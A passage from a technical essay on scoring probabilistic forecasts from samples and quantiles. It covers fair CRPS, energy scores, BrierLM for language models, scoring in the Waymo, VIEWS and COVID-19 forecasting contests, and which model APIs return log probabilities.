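So a perfect forecast scores 10% worse with ten samples than with the full distribution, and 2% worse with fifty. Leutbecher checked this on 200-run weather forecasts for summer 2016 from a model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and found scores 2% worse with 50 runs and 0.5% worse with 200. Extremes need more samples. When only the 98% quantile of a normal distribution was scored, the result was 7% worse with 50 samples and 2% worse with 200.

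The corrected score averages only over pairs of different samples, dividing the double sum by 2m(m − 1) instead of 2m². Suppose the samples are 15, 18 and 22 degrees and the outcome is 17. The average distance to the outcome is 2.67. The three pairs are 3, 4 and 7 degrees apart, so half their average distance is 2.33, and the corrected score is 0.33, compared with 1.11 without the correction.

The error matters even if every model submits the same number of samples, because it is proportional to the spread of the forecast. Suppose the outcomes come from a standard normal distribution and a forecaster can sample from a normal distribution with the right mean and any standard deviation. The following values minimise the expected plain CRPS:

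| Samples per forecast | Inflation for a perfect forecast | Best standard deviation to sample from |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.38 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.83 |
| 50 | 2% | 0.96 |
| 200 | 0.5% | 0.99 |

With ten samples per forecast, an honest forecaster therefore scores worse than one who understates the uncertainty by about a sixth. With the correction, the best standard deviation is 1 for any number of samples m of at least 2.

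### Fair scores

Ferro (2014), in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, calls a score *fair* if samples from the true distribution get the best expected score. The corrected CRPS is fair, unlike the plain one. In his example of an unfair score, a forecaster submits one draw, yes or no, for an event with probability 1/4 and is scored by squared error, where lower is better. A draw from the true distribution has an expected score of 3/8, while always answering no gets 1/4. With more draws, the evaluator scores the fraction that are yes, and the distortion shrinks. The best probability to sample from is still 0 with two draws, but it rises to 0.17 with four and 0.21 with eight.

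A fair score needs at least two draws to be useful. With only one, the expected score is an average of the scores that individual values would get, so the forecaster can do no better than to submit the best-scoring value every time, and no correction can change this.

A fair score also assumes that the samples are random. Ferro points out that a forecaster who can choose the samples has no reason to submit random ones. Under the plain CRPS, for example, the best ten values to submit are the 5%, 15%, 25%, ..., 95% quantiles of the forecaster's distribution. An evaluator using a fair score should draw the samples themselves or otherwise make sure that nobody selected them.

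The samples must also be independent. Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, studies methods that correct each weather run using all the others. The corrected runs are then no longer independent, and the fair CRPS rewards too much spread. In his simplest example, a formula multiplies each run's distance from the average of the runs. If the weather varies a lot from case to case, his result implies that the formula with the best fair CRPS would increase the spread of ten already reliable runs by about 24%, while the formula with the best plain CRPS would not change it. He found the same problem in a neural network that shared information between runs. A network that processed every run separately stayed reliable with both 9 and 100 runs. Ten answers that a language model lists in one reply may also not be independent, since each can depend on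 those before it.

Weather researchers now use fair scores for both testing and training. *Sonny-ENS* (2026) and *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) report the fair CRPS to compare forecasts with different numbers of runs. Fair scores also save computing time during development. ECMWF describes using fair scores from only two to eight runs to predict how a change would affect the CRPS of the full-sized forecast.

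A model trained on the fair CRPS can produce a stray sample without penalty. If all samples but one equal the outcome, the last one can take any value without changing the score, because its distance from the outcome cancels against its distances from the other samples. Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026), in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, use an "almost fair" score that is 95% fair CRPS and 5% plain CRPS. The plain part makes the score worse as the stray sample moves away from the outcome. They list several recent global models that are also trained on the CRPS, including FGN and FourCastNet 3.

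Some evaluators prefer not to apply the correction. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) reports the plain CRPS because its runs come from several separately trained networks and so are not independent draws from one distribution. The paper adds that the plain score better reflects the forecasts users would receive. The software package scoringrules uses the plain version by default for a similar reason. Its *Ensemble forecasts* page explains that decision-makers have only the samples, not the distribution behind them. As with the corrected log score for normal samples, the choice depends on whether the evaluator is grading the simulator or the particular set of samples. It rarely matters with fifty samples but can easily decide a comparison with five or ten.

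### Kernel scores and the energy score

The Brier score and the CRPS belong to a larger family called *kernel scores*. Choose a function K(x, y) that measures how similar two outcomes are. The score, with higher values better, is

E K(X, y) − ½ E K(X, X′)

If K is 1 for identical outcomes and 0 otherwise, the score is half the Brier score. If K is minus the distance between two numbers, the score is minus the CRPS. The forecast distribution appears once in the first term and twice in the second, so the score is at most quadratic in it, and two independent draws are enough to estimate the score without bias.

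Zawadzki and Lahaie (2015), in *Nonparametric Scoring Rules*, studied the version where K is a normal curve. It resembles a kernel density estimate, but the smoothing does not put honest forecasters at a disadvantage, as it can under the log score. The gap between the true distribution's expected score and the forecast's is half the squared distance between the two distributions after both have been smoothed, a distance that machine-learning researchers call the maximum mean discrepancy. The gap is zero for an honest forecast, whatever the width of the curve.

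The width still affects which errors the score can detect. A very wide bump makes the score respond mainly to the forecast's mean, while a very narrow one makes most samples irrelevant. Zawadzki and Lahaie also included pairs that match a sample with itself, which lets a forecaster raise the expected score by submitting more samples. They suggest charging a small fee per sample, but leaving out those pairs would remove the incentive without one.

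For outcomes with several components, such as the temperature in many cities, the usual choice is the *energy score* (lower is better):

E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

where ‖…‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. It is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. Raising the distances to a power between 0 and 2 also works, but squaring them doesn't, because the spread of the forecast then cancels out and only the error of its mean is left. The fair version again averages over pairs of different samples. Lang and colleagues trained one weather model on the almost fair CRPS at each location and another on the fair energy score of the whole map. Their skill was broadly similar, though the energy-score model did somewhat worse in the tropics.

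### BrierLM

*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied both kinds of score to language models. Its CALM models generate several tokens at a time. One network, the autoencoder, compresses each group of four tokens into a list of 128 numbers and can turn the list back into tokens with over 99.9% accuracy. A second network takes the text so far and some random noise, and produces the next list.

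Unlike an ordinary language model, CALM never computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a group of tokens is the chance that the noise leads to any of the lists that decode to that group. Nobody can compute this for a large network, so CALM has no computable perplexity. Shao and colleagues train it with the energy score, using eight draws at each step. They can't use that score to compare models because its size depends on the numbers each autoencoder uses. If an autoencoder doubled all its numbers, the score would double.

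For evaluation they use the two-draw Brier estimate. At each position in a real text, the model sees the true preceding tokens and produces two continuations. *Brier-n* treats the next n tokens as a single outcome, so a continuation counts as a match only if all n tokens are right. The final measure, BrierLM, is the geometric mean of the average scores for n = 1 to 4, multiplied by 100:

BrierLM = 100 × (Brier-1 × Brier-2 × Brier-3 × Brier-4)^(1/4)

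If the four averages were 0.25, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03, BrierLM would be 7.8. Actual scores are similar. On Wikipedia articles, three conventional models with 281, 465 and 849 million parameters scored 6.05, 7.07 and 8.98. Three CALM models with 371 million, 735 million and 1.82 billion parameters scored 5.72, 6.58 and 8.53. The smallest CALM model took 44% less computation to train than the smallest conventional one. Even a perfect model would score far below 100, because the best possible Brier-n is the chance that two independent writers would continue the text with the same n tokens.

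The true distribution maximises all four averages, and therefore their geometric mean, so a model cannot improve its score by producing less varied text. Each Brier-n estimate is unbiased, and the bias of their geometric mean is negligible on a large test set. On a very small test set, the Brier-4 estimate can be negative, and the geometric mean may then have no meaningful value.

To validate BrierLM, Shao and colleagues compared it with cross-entropy, the average log loss per token, on conventional models, for which they could compute both. Across models and stages of training, the Pearson correlation was −0.966 and the rank correlation was −0.991. The correlations are negative because better models have higher BrierLM scores and lower cross-entropy. Shao and colleagues conclude that BrierLM is a trustworthy alternative to perplexity.

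That evidence is weaker than it looks. All the models compared were conventional ones with similar designs, trained on the same data to minimise cross-entropy. Almost any sensible measure improves as such a model trains, so we should expect a high correlation across training stages. We don't know whether BrierLM and the log score would agree about two models of different kinds, such as the largest CALM model (8.53) and the largest conventional one (8.98). Nobody can check this for CALM. A better test would use models that write small blocks of tokens in random order, because researchers can now calculate close upper and lower bounds on their likelihoods.

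Exact matches also become rarer as n grows, which raises the noise. Suppose that 4% of positions give a Brier-4 estimate of 1, 1% give −1 and the rest give 0. The average is 0.03, and over 10,000 independent positions its standard error is 0.0022, or about 7% of the average. The fourth root in BrierLM reduces this error to just under 2% of the score. This noise would make it harder to compare scores of 8.53 and 8.98, but a longer test text would fix that.

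More text does not help Brier-4 compare models on passages that are hard to predict. If one model gives the next four tokens a probability of one in ten thousand and another gives them one in a hundred million, their log scores differ by 9.2, but 2P(y) differs by only 0.0002. Brier-4 therefore measures mostly how well a model predicts stock phrases, names and other predictable text. That may be a fair proxy for overall quality among similar models, but it is less convincing for a new type of model, which might be good at common phrases and poor at everything else, or the reverse.

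BrierLM has not become a standard measure even for related work. In *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision*, Jiang, Zang and Yu (2026) use the Brier score to train a language model that generates text through continuous vectors. But they evaluate it mainly with generative perplexity, and also report perplexity on real text.

### When the Brier score and the log score disagree

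The earlier example of counting matches shows how changing the scoring rule can alter a ranking. A common outcome occurs in 95% of cases, a rare one in 5% and a third never. Model A gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.001 and 0.099, and model B gives 0.85, 0.01 and 0.14. For the CRPS, the outcomes take the values 0, 1 and 2.

| Expected score | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score (higher is better) | −0.445 | −0.385 | B |
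| Brier score (higher is better) | 0.890 | 0.874 | A |
| CRPS (lower is better) | 0.060 | 0.077 | A |

Model A understates the rare outcome's probability by a factor of 50, and B by a factor of 5. The Brier score depends on the squared differences between the forecast and true probabilities, which for this outcome are 0.0024 for A and 0.0016 for B. These affect the score less than the squared differences for the impossible third outcome, which are 0.0098 for A and 0.0196 for B.

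With two draws per case from each model, an evaluator would need about 2,000 cases for A's lead on the Brier score to reach two standard errors. This lead is real, unlike A's earlier lead under the add-one correction, and more draws only make the evaluator more certain of it.

If the rare outcome is a dangerous failure, B is the more useful model, because its estimate of the risk is 1% and A's is 0.1%, while the true risk is 5%. In that case, if there are only a few possible outcomes, the evaluator should estimate the log score by drawing samples until one matches the actual outcome. The Brier score is a better choice when small probabilities don't matter much or when waiting for a match would take too long.

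### Flaws that go unnoticed in many dimensions

A proper score favours the true distribution on average, but an evaluator may need many outcomes to distinguish it from a flawed forecast. Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, measured how often common scores detect known flaws. They built forecasts that each differed from a true distribution by one flaw, and tested whether 30 outcomes were enough to show that the flawed forecast was worse. They set a false alarm rate of 5% and adjusted the size of each flaw so that the exact log score would detect it 80% of the time.

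The tests covered 19 kinds of flaw, including those below. The scores include the *variogram score*, which compares the differences between pairs of components with the differences expected under the forecast, and the *Dawid-Sebastiani score*, which uses only means, variances and correlations. Each range covers two ways of computing the same score.

| Flaw in the forecast | CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score | Dawid-Sebastiani |
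|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean too high in one component | 0.74–0.75 | 0.73–0.76 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Mean too high in all components | 0.77–0.84 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Spread too small in one component | 0.40 | 0.10–0.11 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| All correlations missing | 0.08–0.09 | 0.21–0.25 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| One of several peaks missing | 0.09 | 0.09–0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

These detection rates are averages over problems of different sizes, and for each size Marcotte and colleagues used the number of forecast samples that worked best. Even so, only errors in the mean are easy to detect. The CRPS detects missing correlations little more often than the false alarm rate because it scores each component separately and averages the results. The variogram score misses an error in the mean that all components share, since the error cancels when one component is subtracted from another. Only the log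 score could reliably detect a missing peak.

The number of samples also matters. When a forecast had fewer samples than components, the CRPS and energy score detected an error in the mean less than 20% of the time. They would have needed about 300 outcomes to match the log score's performance with 30. For missing correlations, the energy and variogram scores would have needed hundreds or thousands of outcomes.

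Marcotte and colleagues ran a more realistic test on solar power, forecasting 9,864 values at once, with 100 samples per forecast and 30 outcomes. They fitted a model to real data, treated it as the truth and then damaged its forecasts in three ways. They also calculated how much profit the plants' operator would lose by relying on each damaged forecast.

| Damage | Lost profit | Log score | CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score |
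|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlations removed | 2.3% | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All values multiplied by 1.05 | 3.0% | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 added to all values | 5.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

The energy score usually missed the most expensive error, and the variogram score could not detect it. Published comparisons often use even less data than this. Researchers commonly test on an electricity data set that covers 5,790 points in time but has only 7 outcomes, with 8,880 values per forecast. They also commonly use a Wikipedia data set with 5 outcomes and 60,000 values per forecast.

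These results suggest that a tie on the energy score is weak evidence that two models are equally good, and that a modeller who can supply densities should do so. An evaluator with only samples still shouldn't go back to the log score, because Marcotte and colleagues calculated it from exact densities, and density estimates from samples become unreliable long before 9,864 dimensions.

Researchers disagree about how well the energy score detects errors in the dependence between components. Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021) summarise the dispute in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*. In 2013 Pinson and Tastu examined forecasts of two normally distributed quantities and found that the energy score changed by only 7% even when a forecaster mistook a perfect correlation for none. Scheuerer and Hamill also found it insensitive to dependence and proposed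 the variogram score in 2015.

Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, objected that the percentage change gives little information, because the difference between two forecasts' scores should be judged against its random variation. A change of 7% can be easy to detect if both forecasts' scores rise and fall together. When they used a significance test, the energy score did comparably well, including on dependence. Alexander and colleagues then simulated eight-component data from models fitted to commodity prices, exchange rates and interest rates, and found that a variogram score based on square roots of the differences did better than the energy score.

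Ziel and Berk seem right about the measure. But Marcotte and colleagues also measured differences against random variation, and the energy score still detected missing correlations only about a quarter of the time in cases where the exact log score detected them 80% of the time. Ziel and Berk assumed many samples per forecast. The size of the error also matters, since the energy score detected the missing correlations every time in the solar test. The energy score can therefore detect large errors in dependence, but it needs far more data than the log score to detect small ones.

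An evaluator can cover some of these gaps by using several scores. The CRPS and variogram score tend to miss different flaws, and a weighted sum of proper scores is proper if the weights are positive. The variogram score is quadratic in the forecast distribution, so Lang and colleagues can give a fair version of it. Before relying on any combination, the evaluator can repeat the solar test on the system at hand by treating the model's own samples as the truth, adding a flaw that would matter in practice, and measuring how many outcomes it takes to detect the flaw with those scores.

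## How forecasting contests score samples and quantiles

The organisers of a forecasting contest have to choose a scoring procedure that works for every kind of model before they see the entries. They usually ask for something any entrant can produce, such as samples or quantiles, and compute a score from that. Contests on road traffic and on deaths in armed conflict have tried to keep something close to the log score, while one on COVID-19 abandoned the log score.

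### Simulated traffic: 32 futures per scene

Developers of self-driving cars test their software in simulated traffic, which is useful only if the simulated road users behave like real ones. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest, run by Waymo, to build simulators with realistic road users. Entrants receive a map and 1.1 seconds of recorded movement, then simulate the next 8 seconds in steps of a tenth of a second for up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. They submit 32 simulated futures for each of about 44,500 test scenes.

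The organisers wanted to know how much probability each simulator gave to the recorded future. But a single future can contain about 41,000 numbers (three coordinates and a heading for each road user at each step), and 32 samples are too few to estimate a density in that many dimensions. So they score nine measurements separately. Four describe motion: speed, acceleration, and the same two quantities for turning. Three concern other road users: the distance to the nearest one, the time until a collision at current speeds, and whether a collision happens. The last two are the distance to the edge of the road and whether the road user leaves it.

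The score for each measurement, with higher values better, comes from a histogram:

1. Sort the simulated values into bins, and add 0.1 to the count in every bin so that none is empty.
2. Divide by the total, so that each bin has a probability.
3. Find the probability of the bin that contains the recorded value at each time step.
4. Average the logarithms of these probabilities over the time steps, and exponentiate the result to get a number between 0 and 1.

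The organisers then average over scenes and combine the nine results, giving collisions and road departures each twice the weight of any other result. The published totals are consistent with weights of 0.18 for each of those two and 0.09 for each of the other seven.

The histogram ignores when each value occurred, because the contest treats time steps as independent and pools them. Suppose a real car drives at 10 metres per second for four seconds and then stands still for four. A simulator that reproduces this exactly has half its speeds in one bin and half in another, so the recorded speed has a probability of 0.5 at every step, and the speed score is 0.5. A simulator that reverses the order also gets 0.5. Montali and colleagues chose this treatment so that a simulator would not have to reproduce each manoeuvre at exactly the right moment. As a result, a car that brakes after a crossing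 can get the same speed score as one that brakes before it, and the difference might show up only in the measurements of distance and collision.

These are some of the total scores:

| Simulator | Total score |
|---|---|
| Random movement | 0.155 |
| Constant speed and direction | 0.287 |
| Constant speed and direction, plus random noise | 0.324 |
| Wayformer, 32 identical futures, replanning ten times a second | 0.338 |
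| Wayformer, 32 diverse futures, replanning ten times a second | 0.421 |
| Wayformer, 32 identical futures, replanning twice a second | 0.575 |
| MVTE, the winner in 2023 | 0.645 |
| Replay of the recorded future | 0.722 |

Even a replay of what really happened scores only 0.722, because of the pooling over time. Apart from small effects of the added 0.1, no entry can do better, since a histogram gives the recorded values the highest average log probability when its proportions match theirs exactly. A perfect simulator would score less than 0.722 because it would draw futures from the true distribution instead of copying the one that occurred. Nobody has calculated a perfect simulator's score, so it is hard to say how much of the gap between MVTE and the replay is due to faults in MVTE.

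The three rows for Wayformer, a motion-prediction model, show how diversity and replanning rate affect the score. With ten replans a second, diverse futures scored 25% higher than identical ones (the paper's text gives 11%, which does not match these rows). A substitute for the log score should favor diversity in this way, since 32 copies of one guess give almost no probability to anything else. But how often the model replanned mattered more than diversity. The version with identical futures that replanned twice a second easily beat the diverse one that replanned ten times a second. Montali and colleagues found that models that had not trained on their own simulated output did worse when they replanned more often.

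The last step has a less obvious problem. The log score would average logarithms over scenes, but the contest exponentiates before averaging, so it averages probabilities. This is close to the rule under which a forecaster with a 70% forecast of rain did best by announcing certain rain. Suppose each scene has one car, which collides with something 5% of the time. Ignoring the small added count, a simulator with the right collision rate has an expected collision score of 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. A simulator in which no car ever collides gets 0.95, and the collision score has double weight in the total.

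Several entrants removed collisions on purpose. One searched for combinations of paths that did not cross, and another redrew any future that contained a crash. Montali and colleagues warn that this leaves out rare behaviour found in real driving, including that of distracted drivers, and they suggest adding more collisions and near misses to the data. That would help, but as long as collisions remained a minority of outcomes, the averaging would still give better scores to simulators that understate them. This is awkward for a safety test, because developers need to know how their software handles careless drivers.

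In December 2023 the organisers made the calculation of collisions and road departures more accurate, which raised most scores, and they now keep separate leaderboards for the two versions. The contest's score was still a standard measure of realism in 2026, when Chen, Chang and colleagues used it in *ECoSim* to test simulators that a user can steer. They gave two existing simulators hints from the recorded future, such as a few points along each road user's true path. The distance between the recorded paths and the closest simulated ones fell by up to 83%, but the contest score rose by only 0.02 to 0.03. A true likelihood would probably have risen a great deal with such hints. The score seems to measure mainly whether the traffic behaves realistically in general, which is useful but quite different from the likelihood that the organisers set out to approximate.

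### Deaths in armed conflict: eleven bins

*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* describes a contest to forecast how many people will die each month in armed conflicts that involve a state. Thirteen teams entered. They could forecast deaths by country, or by grid cells about 55 kilometres across in Africa and the Middle East. The main forecasts, made in advance, covered July 2024 to June 2025. The teams also forecast each year from 2018 to 2023, using only data up to the previous October.

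Teams submitted between 15 and 1,000 samples for each forecast. A team with only a single best guess could submit that instead, and the organisers drew samples from a Poisson distribution around it. They warned that this probably understated the uncertainty.

No deaths occurred in 87% of country-months and 99% of cell-months, while a few months had thousands. The main score is the CRPS, calculated from the samples without the small-sample correction. The organisers also wanted a score that depends on the probability near the actual outcome, so they added a version of the log score. They rejected kernel density estimates, citing the instability that Krüger and colleagues had found, which they expected to be worse with so many zeros. With most outcomes at zero, the arbitrary choice of bandwidth would affect nearly every score.

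Their alternative works as follows:

1. Resample every forecast to 1,000 values.
2. Sort the values into eleven bins. Zero deaths has a bin of its own, the next nine bins end at 2, 5, 10, 25, 50, 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 deaths, and the last holds everything higher.
3. Add one to the count in each bin, for a total of 1,011.
4. Take minus the base-2 logarithm of the share in the bin where the outcome fell. The result is in bits, and lower is better.

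If all 1,000 values are in the right bin, the score is −log₂(1,001/1,011), or 0.014. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025), which describes one of the entries, gives this as the score of a perfect prediction. If none are, the score is −log₂(1/1,011), or 9.98, which is the worst possible score. The published article gives the maximum as 6.92 because its example uses natural logarithms.

The resampling step can assign probability to a bin that contains no samples. An early version of *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* works through a forecast with only six samples (0, 0, 0, 2, 11 and 4). If resampling simply repeated each sample equally often, half of the 1,000 values would be zeros, and an outcome of 0 would score 1.01 bits. An outcome of 10 would get the maximum of 9.98 bits, because no sample lies between 6 and 10. The article instead gives scores of 0.92 and 2.46 bits, because the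 resampling uses a software function meant for signals such as sound. The function draws a smooth curve through the samples in the order listed and reads 1,000 values off it. The curve passes through the range from 6 to 10 as it rises from 2 to 11 and falls to 4, so that bin receives about 18% of the probability. Listing the same six samples in another order would produce a different curve and could change the score.

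The organisers say that few forecasts need this treatment, and entrants can avoid it by submitting 1,000 samples. Simply repeating samples would also have a drawback. Suppose a model gives the correct bin a probability of 5%. The forecast would score 4.3 bits if the organisers knew that probability. With 15 samples, there is a 46% chance that none falls in that bin, and the average score after repetition would be about 6.5 bits.

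The early version also says that binning makes the score improper, but the distortion comes from the added counts. The logarithm of a bin's probability is a proper score, though not a strictly proper one, because it does not depend on how a forecast spreads probability within the bin. With the added counts, a forecaster with 1,000 samples who believes that a bin has a 1% chance does best to put about 0.91% of the samples there, and a bin with less than about a 0.1% chance should get none. This hardly matters for ordinary outcomes, but it means that a forecaster has no incentive to warn of a catastrophe with a chance of one in two thousand, even though the organisers' stated purpose includes warning of unlikely catastrophes.

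Entrants can also choose their samples instead of drawing them at random. One team, Drauz and Becker, submitted evenly spaced quantiles of each country's past death counts. Ferro's analysis shows that such quantiles are the best values to submit under the plain CRPS. Submitting them is not dishonest, and they represent the intended distribution better than random draws do. The plain CRPS is therefore a sensible choice for this contest, since the fair version assumes random samples and the organisers, who receive only files of numbers, cannot tell how the samples were produced.

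The CRPS and the binned log score can rank forecasts very differently. The organisers scored several simple benchmarks on the years 2018 to 2023. These are the averages for countries, with lower values better in both columns:

| Benchmark | CRPS | Binned log score |
|---|---|---|
| No deaths anywhere | 56.8 | 1.59 |
| The last known month repeats, with Poisson noise | 158.2 | 1.14 |
| Random draws from all countries over 20 years | 56.2 | 1.14 |
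| The same country's past 12 months | 49.4 | 0.65 |

The forecast based on the past 12 months ranks first on both scores. Repeating the last known month is by far the worst method on the CRPS, but it clearly beats a forecast of no deaths on the log score. Its poor CRPS is due to a single year, 2023, when it carried the death counts of October 2022 forward through all twelve months and averaged 679. Over the other five years it averaged 54.0, better than the 57.5 for the forecast of no deaths. On the log score, 2023 was an ordinary year, because once a forecast has no samples in the right bin, a miss by ten thousand deaths is penalized no more than a miss by ten.

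A few wars therefore strongly influence the CRPS. For the forecast of no deaths, nine of the ten largest values came from Ethiopia and Ukraine, and the tenth came from Yemen. Bolin and Wallin described this problem, in which the cases hardest to predict dominate the average. It may not be a problem for an aid agency, which may well care more about one huge war than about fifty small changes elsewhere, but a researcher comparing methods learns little from a ranking that depends on three countries.

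For grid cells, a forecast of no deaths anywhere ties for the best CRPS among the benchmarks, at 0.45, ahead of the forecast based on each cell's past 12 months, at 0.51. The binned log score reverses the order (0.11 against 0.09). A forecast that never warns of deaths is useless for early warning, so the binned log score seems the better guide at this level, despite its arbitrary settings.

In February 2025, the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), which launched the contest, reported that the same simple benchmark, based on the past 12 months, was leading for both countries and grid cells. A Markov model by Randahl and Vegelius and a Bayesian model by Brandt followed closely for countries, and the models described in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* came next for grid cells. These standings were interim, as the forecast period ran until June 2025, and the organisers planned a full evaluation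 for later that year. PRIO did not report separate rankings for the CRPS and the log score. Judging by the benchmarks, the two scores could easily rank the entrants differently too, especially those that predict large escalations.

The contest's third score requires only two quantiles. For a 90% prediction interval, the *interval score* is the width of the interval plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. A narrower interval reduces the first term, but the second term raises the score whenever the outcome falls outside the interval. The same method can be extended to give a single score for a longer list of quantiles.

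### COVID-19: 23 quantiles

From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from academic, government and industry teams and combined them. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention based its official forecasts on the combination. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* covers the Hub's work up to spring 2022. For each state and each of the next four weeks, teams submitted 23 quantiles for deaths and seven for cases. The 23 levels ran from 1% to 99%, mostly in steps of five percentage points.

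A list of quantiles doesn't determine the density between them, and it constrains the density even less beyond the last one. Suppose the 97.5% quantile is 450 deaths, the 99% quantile is 500, and 900 people die. The forecast gave a 1% probability to everything above 500 but didn't specify how that probability was spread. A normal distribution through the two quantiles has a log score of −19.7 at 900 (higher is better), while a Cauchy distribution through the same two points has −12.5. That 7-point difference could outweigh the score differences from months of ordinary forecasts.

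The Hub used the *weighted interval score* instead. For quantiles q₁, …, q_K at levels τ₁, …, τ_K and an outcome y, it is

WIS = (1/K) Σ 2 (1{y ≤ q_k} − τ_k)(q_k − y)

where 1{y ≤ q_k} is 1 if the outcome is at or below the quantile and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. Each term is a distance multiplied by a weight. If the outcome is above the quantile, the weight is 2τ_k, and if it is below, the weight is 2(1 − τ_k).

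For example, a team gives quantiles of 80, 100 and 150 deaths at the 10%, 50% and 90% levels, and 120 people die. The three terms are 0.2 × 40 = 8, 1 × 20 = 20 and 0.2 × 30 = 6, so the score is 34/3, or 11.3. If 200 people die, the terms are 24, 100 and 90, and the score is 71.3. The 90% quantile's term rises from 6 to 90 because deaths exceeded that quantile, which the team had given only a 10% chance.

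With these weights, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the quantiles they believe. If a forecaster raises a quantile by one death, the penalty grows by 2(1 − τ) when the outcome is below it and shrinks by 2τ when the outcome is above it. These effects cancel on average when the chance of an outcome below the quantile is τ, which is the definition of the quantile. The score is named for the intervals that pairs of quantiles form. The 5% and 95% quantiles together contribute one tenth of the interval score for a 90% interval, and other pairs contribute their own interval scores with different weights.

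The CRPS averages the same penalty over every level between 0 and 1, and the weighted interval score approximates it using only the levels that teams submitted. For a normal forecast with a standard deviation of 1 and an outcome at the mean, the exact CRPS is 0.234, and the 23 levels give 0.213. For an outcome three standard deviations away, the values are 2.44 and 2.25. The approximation is 8 or 9% too low in both cases, so it should rarely change a ranking. With the seven levels used for cases, the score for an outcome at the mean falls to 0.198. Evaluators should therefore compare scores only between forecasts that use the same levels.

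Like the CRPS, the score changes little when a forecast gets the tails wrong. Suppose deaths follow the normal distribution from the earlier example, with a 99% quantile of 500. A team gets all the other quantiles right but reports 450 as its 99% quantile, although the chance of exceeding 450 is 2.5%. This raises its expected score by about 0.03, compared with an average of about 69 for a perfect forecast. The error might matter a great deal to a hospital planning for the worst week, but its effect on the average scores would be too small to notice. A team that gives a disaster a 0.5% chance has no way to report it, since the last quantile is at 99%.

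Teams sometimes submitted wildly wrong forecasts because of software errors or odd reporting in their data. Under the log score, one such week could ruin a team's ranking for the whole season. The weighted interval score handles these errors better because, like the CRPS, it grows only in proportion to the size of the miss.

Teams also skipped some weeks and states. Large outbreaks produce large errors, so a team that skipped forecasting during a surge would look better than it should. The Hub therefore compared teams in pairs, taking the ratio of their average scores on the forecasts both had made, and combined each team's ratios with a geometric mean. It then divided each team's figure by the same figure for a simple baseline, which projected the latest count forward with growing uncertainty. A result of 0.8 means roughly that the team's scores were 20% lower than the baseline's on comparable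 forecasts.

Each week has its own list of quantiles, so the forecast also does not show whether a bad first week makes a bad fourth week more likely, and no scoring formula can recover that information. Two teams could submit identical quantiles even if one expects the weeks to rise and fall together and the other expects them to vary independently. The first team would give a much higher chance to four bad weeks in a row. An organiser who wants to score the four-week total or the height of the peak needs joint samples, in which each draw is a complete path through all four weeks.

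## Recovering probabilities from a language model behind an interface

Unlike contest organisers, who can tell every entrant what to submit, people who test a commercial language model usually have to accept whatever its developer's *application programming interface* (API) returns. The API is the service through which outside software sends the model a prompt and receives a reply. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, but the API may return log probabilities for only a few tokens, or for none. In the scores below, lower is better for log loss and higher is better for the Brier score.

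### What the providers return

This was the position in late 2026. A *reasoning model* is one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

| Provider | Log probabilities | With reasoning switched on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chosen token and some alternatives | None |
| Anthropic | None through its OpenAI-compatible interface | None |
| Google | Up to 20 tokens per position, on some models | Users report none from several recent models |
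| xAI | Up to 20 tokens per position | Unclear |
| DeepSeek | Up to 20 tokens per position | Yes, for the reasoning as well as the answer |

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request log probabilities only if they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none", so they return no log probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, but an evaluator who uses it is testing the model without its reasoning, which may perform quite differently.

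Even with reasoning off, an API may not return the probabilities an evaluation needs, so the API is worth testing before planning an evaluation around it. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, developers compared several earlier models and found that GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 gave a server error when asked for more than one. One developer later got 20 alternatives per token from GPT-5.4 but still got errors from its smaller version.

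Anthropic lets developers call its Claude models with software written for OpenAI's models. *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the log-probability settings as "ignored". The interface silently drops most unsupported settings, so a test script that requests log probabilities will run without an error but won't receive them.

Google's support for log probabilities has varied. Dong (2025) announced them for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, and LangChain, a software library, gives the permitted range as 1 to 20 candidates. But a developer who posted *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* received an error message that the Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro previews did not support the feature, although it had worked until that day. In August 2026 another developer, J_Kvt, posted *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1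 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, reporting that the two newer models returned no log probabilities while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. All of these reports concern models older than Gemini 4.

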